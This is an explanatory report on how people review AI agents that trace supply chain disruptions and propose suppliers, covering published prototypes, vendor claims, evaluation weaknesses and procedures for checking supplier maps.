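# Human review of AI agents that map supply chain risks and act on disruptions

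## What supply chain agents do and where a person can step in

A supply chain is the set of companies that turn raw materials into a finished product and bring it to the customer. Manufacturers group their suppliers into tiers by how far removed they are. A Tier 1 supplier sells directly to the manufacturer, a Tier 2 supplier sells to a Tier 1 supplier, and so on back to the mine or refinery. A disruption is an event that threatens supply anywhere in the chain, such as a fire, strike, sanction or insolvency. Most companies know their Tier 1 suppliers well because they pay those suppliers' invoices, but they know very little about suppliers further back.

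This example uses an invented firm and invented figures. The firm makes 900 industrial water pumps a month and buys from 70 Tier 1 suppliers. One of them, a seal maker, supplies the shaft seals that keep water out of the motor. It buys ceramic rings from a Tier 2 supplier, which buys silicon carbide powder from a Tier 3 plant abroad. The pump maker keeps five weeks of seals in stock. If the powder plant burns down, its staff won't tell the pump maker, because they have never heard of it. The pump maker's buyer learns of the fire when the seal maker misses a delivery, perhaps two months later. By then, the plant's other customers have bought the remaining powder.

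A supplier map, which records who supplies whom with what, closes some of that gap. Companies usually store it as a graph, in which each point stands for a company and each line for a supply link. An analyst who reads about the fire can look up the plant and follow the lines to the pump maker. Somebody then has to decide what to do. The usual remedies are a larger order, a different route or another supplier. Many of them lead to a purchase order, which commits the company to buy a stated quantity at a stated price by a stated date. Once the supplier has accepted the order, backing out can be expensive.

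Companies automated parts of supply chain work long ago. A stock system that reorders 500 seals whenever the count falls below 300 follows a fixed rule well, but it cannot interpret news reports. A language model can, because it is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and write prose. An agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps, use tools such as web search or database queries, and act in company systems. With a news feed and a supplier map, an agent can raise an alert that a disruption may affect the company. It can also draft a purchase order to fix the problem and, if the company permits it, send the order.

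### In the loop and on the loop

Companies supervise these agents in two main ways. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The reviewer is the person who checks an agent's finding or approves its action.

Suppose the pump maker's agent drafts an order for 600 seals from a second seal maker. With a human in the loop, the draft waits until a buyer approves it. With a human on the loop, the order goes out at once and appears on the buyer's screen, where she can cancel it. If she is ill that day and doesn't respond, the order is held in the first case but goes through in the second. While an order waits for approval, other customers may book the second seal maker's capacity. Sending it at once costs money whenever the agent was wrong, and the buyer's oversight protects the company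 only while the order can still be cancelled.

A company can also vary how much an agent does on its own according to circumstances. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a retail agent that may normally replace one verified supplier with another without asking. During a disruption, it must send the proposed substitution and its reasoning to the supply chain manager. The agent made the right choice in all ten runs of this scenario, with the request worded differently each time and about 0.6 seconds of added delay. This was a small test of whether the agent follows a rule its designers wrote down, and it did not measure what the manager did next. The design is still sensible, because a normally routine swap may be a mistake when many other buyers are looking for the same part.

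### Seven agents and two review points

In *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (January 2026), AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup describe a complete system of this kind, including its prompts, and call it "minimally supervised". Their motive is that companies have poor visibility beyond their Tier 1 suppliers. They give inconsistent figures for the share of disruptions that begin in those deeper tiers, with over a third in one passage and over half in another.

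The system first needs a supplier map that reaches down to about Tier 4 and includes each company's location and industry. AlMahri and colleagues suggest buying one from a data provider such as Bloomberg or FactSet, or building one from internal purchasing records. Seven agents then work in sequence, each passing its output to the next in a fixed data format.

The first agent is the disruption monitoring agent. Its prompt, the language model's standing instructions, gives it the role of an expert in supply chain risk. It reads a news article, classifies the event, lists the countries, industries and companies mentioned, and writes questions for the map. After an earthquake in Japan, for instance, it would ask which of the company's Tier 1 suppliers are there. In the version that AlMahri and colleagues tested, a person has to find the article and give it to the agent.

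The knowledge graph query agent turns those questions into database queries. It matches company names to entries in the map, traces suppliers outward from the company one tier at a time, and keeps every chain that touches an affected country or industry. The language model has to fill in the query correctly, but ordinary program code does the tracing, so the same query always returns the same chains.

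Next, the product search agent searches the web for what each firm in a chain sells to the next and labels each link with what it finds. The network visualizer agent draws the affected part of the network, with high-risk firms in red. The risk manager agent gives each Tier 1 supplier a score, which is higher when the disruption reaches further among the firms behind that supplier, and passes on the ten suppliers with the highest scores. It scores only Tier 1 suppliers because they are usually the only ones a company can deal with directly.

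The sixth agent, called the Chief Supply Chain Officer (CSCO), turns the scores into an action plan. The plan is to replace a supplier that scores 0.6 or above, monitor it more closely if it scores from 0.45 to 0.59, and carry on as usual if it scores lower. The process then pauses for a human reviewer to approve, revise or override the plan.

The alternative sourcing agent receives only approved plans. It searches the web for other suppliers of the part at risk, then has the query agent check the map to see whether the disruption affects a candidate's own suppliers. Its proposal goes to human reviewers for final validation, and the system stops there without sending a purchase order.

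Both human review points come late, after six agents have done their work. At the pump maker, the reviewer might open a plan that recommends replacing the seal maker because of a fire two tiers behind it. An experienced buyer would probably call the seal maker first to ask how much powder the ring maker has in stock and whether it can buy more elsewhere. She would also know that a second seal maker is no help if it gets its rings from the same place. The sourcing agent's check of the map addresses that last point, but the buyer has to make the phone call herself.

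### The Mercedes-Benz case

AlMahri and colleagues go through the steps in a simulation, running the system as if it belonged to Mercedes-Benz's risk department, with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the disruption. Their map shows 33 Mercedes-Benz suppliers at Tier 1, 88 at Tier 2, 978 at Tier 3 and 2,467 at Tier 4.

None of the 33 direct suppliers is in Russia or Ukraine, so a buyer who checked only Tier 1 would have missed the risk. One of those suppliers is Johnson Matthey, a British chemicals company that sells catalysts to Mercedes-Benz. It depends on a Tier 2 supplier, the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel. The product search agent labelled Norilsk Nickel's output as nickel, palladium and platinum. Palladium is used in the catalysts of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust gas, so a Russian mine matters to a German car plant that has no contract with it.

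The risk manager agent put Johnson Matthey and Siemens at the top of its list. The CSCO agent recommended a second source of catalysts, more flexible contracts and more financial protection against losses. The alternative sourcing agent then proposed Umicore, a Belgian chemicals company, as a substitute for Johnson Matthey, and found no Russian suppliers upstream of it in the supply chain map.

The example illustrates well why it is useful to trace suppliers beyond Tier 1, but it is a weak test of early warning. AlMahri and colleagues chose the war partly because its effects on critical materials were already well documented, and they gave the monitoring agent the Britannica website's article on the invasion rather than the confused first reports of an event. The check on Umicore also depends on how complete the map is, because a supplier whose risky link is missing from the map looks the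 same as one with no such link. A reviewer would still have to ask whether Umicore could make the right catalyst, in what quantity, how soon and at what price. AlMahri and colleagues mention ranking candidates by cost, lead time, quality and capacity as a possible extension.

In describing the deeper chains in the case, AlMahri and colleagues name Glencore, a commodities group headquartered in Switzerland, among the Russian suppliers. This small error shows what an expert adds, because someone who buys metals for a living would notice it at once and would want to know where the label came from before acting on anything else in the same chain.

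### What the accuracy figures measure

For the formal test, two experts in supply chain risk studied the map and invented 30 disruptions, ten each for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Fifteen were economic crises, six were geopolitical events, and there were three each of strikes, natural disasters and cyberattacks. The map contained affected suppliers in 23 scenarios and none in the other seven, where the right answer was to find nothing. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A full run took 3.83 minutes on average and cost $0.0836, and the slowest took just under seven minutes.

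AlMahri and colleagues scored four of the seven agents against answers that experts had worked out by hand. Precision is the share of an agent's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In an invented example, a fire affects ten of the pump maker's suppliers, and an agent names nine, eight of them correctly. Precision is 8/9, or 0.89, recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.84. F1 gives false alarms and missed suppliers equal weight, but a missed supplier is worse for the pump maker because it can stop the assembly line, while a false alarm takes up an hour or two of an analyst's time.

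| Agent | What it had to get right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption monitoring | Countries, industries and companies in the article | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Knowledge graph query | Chains of suppliers that the disruption touches | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Risk manager | The ten riskiest Tier 1 suppliers, with each score within 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| CSCO | The right action for each of those suppliers | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

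AlMahri and colleagues report F1 scores "between 0.962 and 0.991" in their abstract. That range leaves out the lowest score in their results, 0.899, which was for the CSCO agent that decides what to do. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the system's recommendations scored higher than they did.

The experts built the answer key by tracing the correct chains by hand in the same map that the agents used. A supplier missing from the map was therefore also missing from the answer key, and its absence did not lower the system's score. The map is also a static snapshot, as AlMahri and colleagues acknowledge, while real suppliers merge, close and change customers. The evaluation did not test how well the map matches the world, so the 0.980 measures only how well the query agent reads the map.

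The CSCO agent's score similarly reflects how reliably it followed a rule with three cases, which ordinary code could follow without error. The experts derived the "right" action from the same thresholds that the agent had to apply, replacement at 0.6 and closer monitoring at 0.45. The test did not assess whether replacing those suppliers would have been wise. Human raters separately marked the agent's written explanations, with uneven results. The tolerance on the risk scores also allows errors that change the recommended action. If the true score is 0.61 and the agent reports 0.52, the answer counts as correct because the difference is less than 0.1, yet the recommended action drops from replacing the supplier to monitoring it more closely.

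The mix of scenarios was also easier than in real use, because 23 of the 30 disruptions affected the company. In a live news feed, the great majority of fires, strikes and bankruptcies will have nothing to do with the pump maker, so even a low rate of false alarms per article could produce more false alerts than true ones. The seven scenarios that did not affect the company are too few to estimate that rate.

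AlMahri and colleagues did not score the product search, network visualizer or alternative sourcing agents, explaining that these agents are optional, call for subjective judgement or depend on outside data. That is a fair reason not to score a diagram. The missing score is more worrying for the sourcing agent, which names a company that the manufacturer might give its next large order.

### How one misreading empties the result

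AlMahri and colleagues publish a standard deviation beside each average, which helps show how the errors were distributed. The query agent's average recall of 0.975, with a standard deviation of 0.137, is consistent with 29 perfect scenarios and one in which it found a quarter of the chains. The risk manager agent's average of 0.962 and standard deviation of 0.196 match 25 perfect scenarios and one total failure. (Thirty scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce that pair of numbers, so a few scenarios were apparently left out of this average.) On this reading, the tracing and scoring agents get nearly every run right and occasionally fail almost completely, rather than making a small error in every run.

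If the monitoring agent extracts the wrong details from the article, the query agent searches the map with the wrong terms and finds no affected chains. The risk manager agent then has no suppliers to score, and the CSCO agent has nothing to decide. This could happen even though the monitoring agent had a perfect recall of 1.000, and the scoring rules probably explain why. AlMahri and colleagues count an extraction that is partly right but incomplete as a false positive, which lowers precision but not recall. Their claim that perfect recall ensures that the system misses no critical disruption is therefore too strong.

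Suppose the news report names the group that owns the powder plant, and the monitoring agent records the country of the group's headquarters instead of the country where the plant burned. The query then finds none of the pump maker's suppliers. The buyer receives no plan, and the five-week supply of seals runs down while she works on something else. To her, this looks the same as one of the seven scenarios in which an empty result was correct. She can't catch the mistake at either of the system's review points, because both come later in the process and she has no plan to reject.

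AlMahri and colleagues read the same pattern more favourably. They argue that the system confines errors to the first stage, and that the fixed calculations afterwards keep an error from growing. The arithmetic does prevent this, which is a real advantage over a design that uses a language model at every step, but a first-stage error can wipe out the whole result without growing. They sensibly propose extracting information from the same article several times independently, or using a filter to hold back extractions with low confidence. They also recommend that practical versions attach a confidence score to each agent's output, which their own system does not do. A newer model than GPT-4o may well misread fewer articles, but every later agent would still depend on the first one.

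AlMahri and colleagues compare their system's 3.83 minutes with an average of five days for human teams and conclude that it cuts response time by about three orders of magnitude, but the two figures cover different work. The five days come from a survey of 1,800 supply chain leaders by IDC, a market research firm, sponsored by Kinaxis, which sells supply chain software. Kinaxis' press release, *New Research Finds 83% of Supply Chains Can’t Respond to Disruptions*, gives five days as the average time that companies take to respond to a disruption. Responding includes meetings, calls to suppliers, negotiation and approval as well as analysis. The 3.83 minutes start after somebody has chosen the article and cover the agents' reasoning, queries, calculations and web searches. The description of what they include doesn't mention either human review. The agents trace a chain faster than a person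 can, but how much sooner a company would have its replacement parts is unknown.

AlMahri and colleagues also did not test the reviews. They list as future work a study of how supply chain managers check and use the agents' recommendations. The two review points are part of the design, but there is no evidence yet on how many bad plans or unsuitable suppliers a reviewer would stop at either one.

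### Agents in company use in 2026

Researchers continue to publish prototypes. *Flowr* (2026) describes agents for supermarket restocking and distinguishes this daily work from the disruption tracing of AlMahri and colleagues. *AutoMARS* (2026) presents agents that compare many locations in parallel for disaster, environmental, transport and socioeconomic risks. It is harder to establish which agents companies run every day, because most accounts come from firms that sell or use the software.

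Two vendors describe products close to the system above, and both promise a human in the loop. In Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact*, an agent in the company's Dynamics 365 business software matches a supplier's message about a delay to the purchase order and summarises the effect on stock, sales orders and production. The procurement lead then reviews the recommended response. Because the process starts with a supplier's message, it would not have detected the fire at the powder plant until the seal maker wrote in. Resilinc's *Disruption Agent*, a product brochure, describes software closer to the full system. It scans news in more than 100 languages, ranks events by supplier tier, recovery time and revenue at risk, and sends automated reminders to suppliers. Resilinc promises that the customer's team "stays in control of critical decisions", but the brochure does not define which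 decisions are critical.

The trade press makes bolder claims. An article by the law firm Foley & Lardner on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, says that Walmart uses agents to restock and reroute shipments autonomously, and that Flexport, a freight forwarder, leaves about 40% of its forwarding operations to agents. It cites no source for either claim. *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post by CallSphere, a company that sells voice agents, repeats the 40% figure and attributes it to a March 2026 Flexport announcement, but its sources section is empty.

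Flexport's own statements are more modest. In February, Flexport (2026) announced agents for tasks including customs audits, tariff refunds and better use of container space. Its product page presents recommendations for filling containers "for approval and execution", which again puts a human in the loop. The Loadstar reported that Ryan Petersen, the chief executive, told a shipping conference that an AI check of customs entries before filing had cut the error rate from 1.8% to 0.2%. Those are the company's own figures. Petersen also stressed that Flexport has its own people in more than 40 locations solving problems on the ground. The 40% share appears neither on the product page nor in the conference report, and it deserves no weight without a first-hand source.

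The Walmart claim is partly true. Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico, Self-Healing Inventory, that automatically redirects surplus stock to the stores that need it most, and credits it with saving more than $55 million. But Walmart lists its "agentic AI tools" separately, and those answer employees' questions about problems such as short deliveries and recommend next steps. Redirecting goods that Walmart already owns is also a much smaller commitment than ordering from a new supplier. The line about AI that can "reroute shipments on the fly" comes from a Fortune (2025) article on Walmart and Amazon, in which a consultant describes current AI systems in general. In May 2025 Walmart stated its intent, writing that many of its copilot tools were on their way to becoming fully autonomous agents.

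The only documented case of software dealing directly with Walmart's suppliers is an older one. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported on a chatbot that negotiated contract terms. Its maker, Pactum, claimed negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once and average savings of 3%. These figures also come from a vendor, and they cover routine bargaining rather than disruptions such as fires or strikes.

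Surveys give only a rough picture of these agents because they record what executives report about AI of every kind. In late 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Some 56% called the integration of AI with older systems a major challenge, and 50% reported limited in-house expertise. In May 2026, Gartner added that only 17% of supply chain organisations were pursuing an immediate, thorough redesign of their processes. CCJ's *Gartner survey reveals fragmented AI implementation prevents scalability* (2026), a trade-press report, also gives a figure of 17%, but for the share of supply chain AI pilots that scale successfully. Even so, AI accounted for 67% of digital investment in supply chains by August 2026, according to Gartner, although 55% of supply chain chiefs were unclear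 about the return on it.

None of these companies or surveys reports how often agents in daily use misjudge disruptions, or how often reviewers overrule them. Microsoft cites a Gartner prediction that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention. Gartner also expects spending on supply chain software with agents to reach $53 billion by 2030. In the same release, it advises companies to keep appropriate levels of human-in-the-loop control over supply chain decisions, particularly early in deployment.

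## Checking the supplier map

The agents that AlMahri and colleagues tested took their supplier map as given. Before relying on a map, a reviewer needs to know where its links came from, because filings, customs records, websites and computer predictions lead to different mistakes.

### Where the links come from

Commercial databases rely on what companies publish. For *Using supply chain databases in academic research*, Culot, Podrecca and colleagues (2023) interviewed the providers of three such databases, Bloomberg, FactSet and Mergent. Analysts read annual reports, transcripts of investor calls, press releases and company websites, and record each supply relationship they find. US rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that brings in more than 10% of its revenue. Most relationships come to light because a supplier names its customer, so an unlisted, family-owned ring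 maker may never appear.

FactSet also draws on customs records. According to *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023), these include bills of lading, which carriers issue for shipments. They can reveal private companies that export, but domestic deliveries leave no customs record. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) warns that FactSet's overall coverage still leans towards US-listed firms, large firms and large transactions.

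Language models have made company websites a practical source too. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) mapped the semiconductor industry using archived pages from chip companies' websites. They kept the pages that linked to another company on their list and gave about 200,000 of them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each page, the model returned one digit that stood for supplier, customer, partner, owner, subsidiary or no clear relationship. The job cost around $130 and connected more than 1,300 firms.

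Inference fills gaps that no document covers. In link prediction, a program learns from known links which other pairs of companies probably trade with each other. *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI* (2024) explains that pairing companies by similarity alone fails because similar companies tend to be competitors. *Reconstructing supply networks* (2023) notes that researchers first developed link prediction for supply chains to recommend new partners to companies. A high score could therefore mean only that two firms would suit each other.

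In *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence* (2021), nine supply chain experts looked for evidence of 180 predicted links and found it for about 21%, or nearly 39% where the supplier was a US company. Some of the other predictions may be true, since many contracts are private. Even so, a predicted link is a poor reason to replace a supplier without first asking the supplier about it.

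### Four kinds of error

Missing links are the hardest errors to notice. Köse and colleagues checked their model against 100 pages that people had read and labelled, and it found 70% of the relationships there. That figure is probably too high, because they balanced the sample to keep pages without an identified relationship from dominating it, and those are the pages where overlooked relationships are found. Most real links don't appear on any page. Tax records, the closest thing to a census, show an average of 30 to 50 links per firm, far more than companies publish. The web archive had also failed to capture the site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Köse and colleagues noticed this and added its press releases separately. Anyone who knows the industry would notice that TSMC was missing, but nobody outside the trade would notice the absence of a lesser-known supplier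 such as a powder plant.

False links lead buyers to spend time on problems they don't have. About 12% of the relationships that Köse and colleagues' model reported were wrong. Databases contain false links too. FactSet can list two branches of one conglomerate in different countries as supplier and customer, although the goods never left the group.

Links also go out of date. Bloomberg keeps a relationship for four years after a company discloses it, on the grounds that an average contract lasts that long. Culot and colleagues point out that the start date in all three databases is the day an analyst processed the information. For companies listed outside the United States, that can be up to a year after the annual report came out. Research on tax records, cited by Köse and colleagues, puts the turnover of links at around 55% a year. Many of the links that change are probably small or occasional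 purchases, so a maker of specialised seals will change its ring supplier less often. Even so, a four-year-old link is worth confirming by phone.

The last error is to merge separate companies or enter one company twice. Köse and colleagues treat all firms that share a web domain as one, so several Sony subsidiaries become a single point on the map. That is fine for studying an industry, but a buyer needs to know which plant burned down. Entering one company twice can be worse. Suppose the pump maker's map lists the ring maker under both its old name and its new one, with a different seal maker attached to each. The two seal makers then look like independent sources, even though both would stop on the same day if the ring maker shut down.

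### How Helicase builds a map for one question

*Helicase* (Long, Zhao et al., 2026) describes agents that build a small map for each question, such as which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines. No single document contains the answer, so the agents have to find the mines, the refiners that buy from them, the battery makers that buy from the refiners, and the Tesla factories at the end of the chain.

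A planner agent first breaks the question into tasks. Search agents run one to ten searches per task and read web pages, PDF reports, spreadsheets and public social media posts. Reasoning agents combine the findings and work out what they imply for the map. Coding agents then update the map in a fixed format by adding, merging or correcting companies and links. The planner sets further tasks based on the most uncertain parts of the new map. The cycle ends when overall uncertainty has changed by less than 5% for three rounds in a row, or after ten rounds (twenty for the hardest questions). The Tesla question took five rounds and produced a map with 28 points and 45 links.

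Long and colleagues score uncertainty from 0 to 1 at three levels. To score an action, such as a search, a language model compares the answers from parallel searches. It gives a low score if they report the same facts and a high one if they contradict each other. The score for the search path is the average similarity between each new task and the most similar earlier one, so a high score means that the agents are repeating earlier work. This score helps the planner decide whether to change direction or stop, but it doesn't measure whether a link is true.

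The third level is the stored graph, where every company and link has its own uncertainty. A new link takes the lowest uncertainty among the actions that found it. After that, each action that supports the link reduces the figure by multiplication:

new uncertainty = old uncertainty × uncertainty of the supporting action

Confidence is 1 minus uncertainty. In an invented example, a search suggests that the ring maker buys from the powder plant, with an uncertainty of 0.4. Two more searches support the link, each with the same uncertainty. Multiplying the three uncertainties gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so confidence rises from 60% to about 94%.

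That is reasonable if the three searches found separate evidence. If all three found copies of one entry in a trade directory, they added no evidence and confidence should still be 60%. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake repeated across analyst reports and trade press will get high confidence, that detecting such copying is an unsolved problem, and that somebody could get the same effect by planting false claims on several websites. The formula also multiplies uncertainty by a number below 1, which can only lower it. Even a supporting search with badly conflicting results, scored at 0.9, lowers a link's uncertainty from 0.4 to 0.36. Confidence in a link never falls unless an agent corrects the link itself.

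### The SCQA benchmark

To test the system, Long and colleagues wrote Supply Chain Query Assessment (SCQA), a set of 80 questions in four groups of 20. The groups differ in whether a question takes one search or several connected searches to answer, and whether the facts are in prominent public sources or scattered and hard to find. Annotators compiled the correct answers from primary sources, and experts in the field reviewed those answers.

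| Steps and visibility | Example | Measure | Helicase | Claude Opus 4.6 | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, easy to find | Does a certain Pantene shampoo contain sodium lauryl sulfate? | Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Several steps, easy to find | Which baby products does Johnson & Johnson make in the USA with aloe vera? | F1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
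| One step, hard to find | Who is the main US supplier of potatoes for McDonald's fries? | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Several steps, hard to find | Which Procter & Gamble hair products contain both panthenol and biotin, and which suppliers do they share? | Graph F1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Graph F1 gives 60% of the weight to finding the right companies and other entities and 40% to finding the right links between them. Helicase scored 0.83 on links alone. Another language model, ChatGPT 5.5, judged whether answers matched. Experts checked its decisions on 20 questions and agreed with more than 90% of them.

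The margins are large, but the systems differed in both their models and their web access. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had to answer without web access. ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two general methods for organising an agent's reasoning, could search the web but ran on a weaker model, Qwen3-235B. Opus still beat both of them in every group. Long and colleagues did not test Opus with web search, the alternative a company would actually consider.

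Tests that removed parts of the system give better evidence for its design. On the hardest group of questions, graph F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the planner ignored uncertainty, and to 0.45 when one agent did all the work. Each score is an average over 20 questions, so small differences mean little, but the 0.40 drop with a single agent is hard to attribute to chance.

The potato questions gave the most useful result for a reviewer. Helicase answered all 20 correctly but cited suitable sources for only 13 (65%). A buyer who received one of the other seven answers would have had a correct answer but no good way to check it. Although the answers were described as "hard to find", all of them were on the public web. The test did not cover private contracts, where many Tier 3 links are found.

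### What a confidence score establishes

Confidence scores are well calibrated if links scored at 90% are true nine times in ten. Long and colleagues call their scores calibrated and report an error of 0.25, which is the absolute difference between the average confidence of all the facts in a map and the share of those facts that are correct. An error of 0.25 could mean an average confidence of 90% when only 65% of the facts are right, a wide gap for a buyer about to change suppliers.

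A smaller error would not show that the confidence scores are reliable either, because the calculation compares only averages. For example, a map might have ten links, of which five are true with a confidence of 10% and five are false with a confidence of 90%. The average confidence is 50% and half the links are true, so the error is zero, yet a buyer who followed the scores would trust the five false links. A company can test its own map more strictly by grouping links by score, checking a few dozen in each group, and seeing whether links scored at 90% are true more often than links scored at 60%.

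The scores do show which claims the agents found in consistent form, which helps direct attention. In the Tesla map, links between factories and products had uncertainties below 0.10, while those between mines and refiners were above 0.30, so the map was weakest for the part of the supply chain that a car company knows least about. Long and colleagues suggest that a manager can act on high-confidence facts at once and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. They leave a workflow for that review to future work, so nobody knows yet how many errors it would catch. It would also miss false claims that many websites repeat, a problem they warn about themselves, because those claims would be rated high-confidence and not sent to the analyst.

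### Measurements of maps already in use

Independent measurements of commercial maps are rare. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the most direct one. The US Air Force assessed three commercial mapping tools in 2024 and found them 60 to 70% accurate. The tools reported risks where there were none and also missed suppliers. The published figure doesn't separate the two errors, so a buyer can't tell whether the inaccuracies would mostly lead to unnecessary phone calls or leave dependencies undetected. An official in one weapons programme told GAO that a tool showed too many unverified relationships to be reliable. But another programme was able to plan around a risk after a tool flagged a change of leadership at a company with suspected foreign ties.

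An older check had a much better result. *Credit risk and companies' inter-organizational networks* (2016) compared Bloomberg's list of Apple suppliers with the top 200 that Apple publishes, and found 191 of the 200, or 95.5%, on Bloomberg's list. But Bloomberg listed 695 suppliers in all, and the comparison can't show how many of the other 504 were real. Apple is also among the most closely watched companies in the world, so a maker of 900 pumps a month should expect much thinner coverage.

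Government records have similar gaps, which people have found by investigating further. The main federal purchasing database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter jet, because it records one country per contract and no subcontractors. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, found Chinese magnets in the aircraft and reported them. Officials visiting the F-35 factory discovered that robotic arms on the assembly line came from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. The Department of Defense (DOD) mapped three tiers of suppliers for the MQ-9 Reaper drone and found them mostly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study found Chinese involvement further down the supply chain.

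### A procedure for reviewing the map

A company can't confirm thousands of links, so it has to decide how much each one matters and how good the evidence for it is. The first step is to grade every link by the best original evidence supporting it.

| Grade | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The company's own invoices, or a written answer from the supplier that names the part and the plant | The supplier has since changed its source |
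| B | A filing, website or press release from one of the two companies, or a customs record | The contract has ended, or the document names a parent company instead of a plant |
| C | A news report, directory or database entry with no original document | Several entries copy one mistake |
| D | A prediction or an agent's inference | The two companies have never traded |

An agent can propose the grades, but a reviewer should open the original document before accepting a B, because ten pages that repeat one directory entry are still grade C.

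The second step is to confirm with suppliers any link that would change the plan if it turned out to be false. If the pump maker is about to replace its seal maker because of the fire at the powder plant, it should first ask the seal maker where its rings come from. An open question works better than "Do you buy from this ring maker?", which invites a quick yes. The buyer should also ask which plant made the rings, when the last delivery arrived and whether there is a second source. She should put the same questions to the proposed replacement, whose own link to the powder plant may be missing from the map. Any link that could trigger an import ban needs confirming too.

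The hard part of checking the map is getting suppliers to answer. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, tried to gather data from 63 suppliers. GAO reports that 37 agreed, 22 declined or never replied, and four were still deciding. Only five had given complete answers. The suppliers that declined said that no contract required it, it meant extra work, they lacked the resources, or the information was proprietary. A seal maker also has a good commercial reason for secrecy, since a customer who knows its sources can buy from them directly.

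Disclosing a risk can also cost a supplier money. After the Chinese magnets came to light, F-35 production stopped for six months at a time in 2023 and 2024, and so did DOD's payments. If a buyer cancels orders whenever a supplier admits to a risk, suppliers will soon stop reporting risks. DOD officials and industry representatives suggested limiting requests to critical parts or to programmes early in the buying process, because the data is difficult and expensive to get once a contract is signed. GAO recommended testing contract requirements for this data. In a later status note, GAO said that DOD was working on rules for the data vendors must submit and expected to finish by June 2026. The pump maker can add a data clause to its next seal contract and keep its list of questions short. If a supplier doesn't answer, the link keeps its old grade.

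Third, the reviewer checks a random sample of the remaining links, including those with high confidence scores. Suppose the pump maker's map has 2,400 such links, and a buyer checks 100 and finds that 12 are false or out of date. The best estimate is that 12% of the 2,400 are wrong, or about 290 links, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 20%. If she had checked the 100 most doubtful links instead, she would have corrected more errors but learned little about the rest.

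Finally, every link needs the date of its evidence and the date somebody last checked it. The date a database added the link cannot replace either. A company can then set a time limit, perhaps a year for parts whose shortage would stop the assembly line, after which a link drops a grade until somebody checks it again.

### How doubt builds up along a path

An alert about a distant supplier depends on every link in between. Suppose the map shows four uncertain links behind the seal maker: to the ring maker, the powder plant, a sand processor and a quarry. Each link is 90% likely to be real, and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. In this invented example, the chance that the whole path is real is

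0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%.

An alert about the quarry therefore has a one in three chance of following a path that doesn't exist, even though each link seemed fairly likely to be correct on its own.

Multiplying the probabilities of four links that are each 90% likely to be correct gives 66% for the whole path, which assumes that the links' errors are independent. Links that share a source don't meet that assumption. If all four come from one market report that is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the path is 90% likely to be correct, the same as a single link. If no two links are ever wrong in the same case, the path is only 60% likely to be correct. The multiplied figure lies between those limits, so a reviewer who knows that the links share a source should not treat 66% as exact.

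Copying within the evidence for one link does more damage, because it makes the 90% itself wrong. In the earlier example, three copies of a directory entry raised confidence in a link from 60% to about 94%. A path of four such links seems 77% likely, but at the correct figure of 60% per link it is 13% likely. The reviewer should therefore count original documents before multiplying the link probabilities.

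### Estimating how many suppliers are missing

A random sample of links can't reveal a missing one, because it isn't there to draw. Two separate sources can give a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose one database lists 80 suppliers in the pump maker's chain, customs records show 60, and 40 appear in both (invented figures again). The customs records contain 40 of the database's 80, or half. If they contain half of all suppliers, then their 60 must be half of about 120:

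80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different suppliers, so about 20 of the estimated 120 are in neither. The calculation doesn't identify them. To find some, a buyer can pick a few parts from the warehouse, trace each one back by telephone, and check whether the companies involved are on the map.

The estimate assumes that appearing in one source makes a supplier no more likely to appear in the other. In practice, both sources tend to favour large, well-known firms, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out suppliers that neither source could ever detect. Errors in the lists can push the estimate up. If ten of the shared suppliers are spelled differently in the two lists, the apparent overlap falls to 30 and the estimated total rises to 160, with 50 suppliers apparently missing from both. If 20 of the suppliers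 found only in the database are false entries, the corrected estimate is about 90 suppliers, ten of them in neither list.

Two real comparisons show how much depends on the choice of sources. Köse and colleagues compared their website map with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the firms in both, S&P had 3,031 supply links and the website map had 1,692, with 380 in common. They stress that 78% of their links are new to S&P, which is a real gain if most are correct, but the websites yielded only one in eight of S&P's links. The formula gives a total of about 13,500 links, an estimate they don't make themselves, and the two sources together hold less than a third of that total. The estimate is rough because the sources cover different years and some links are false.

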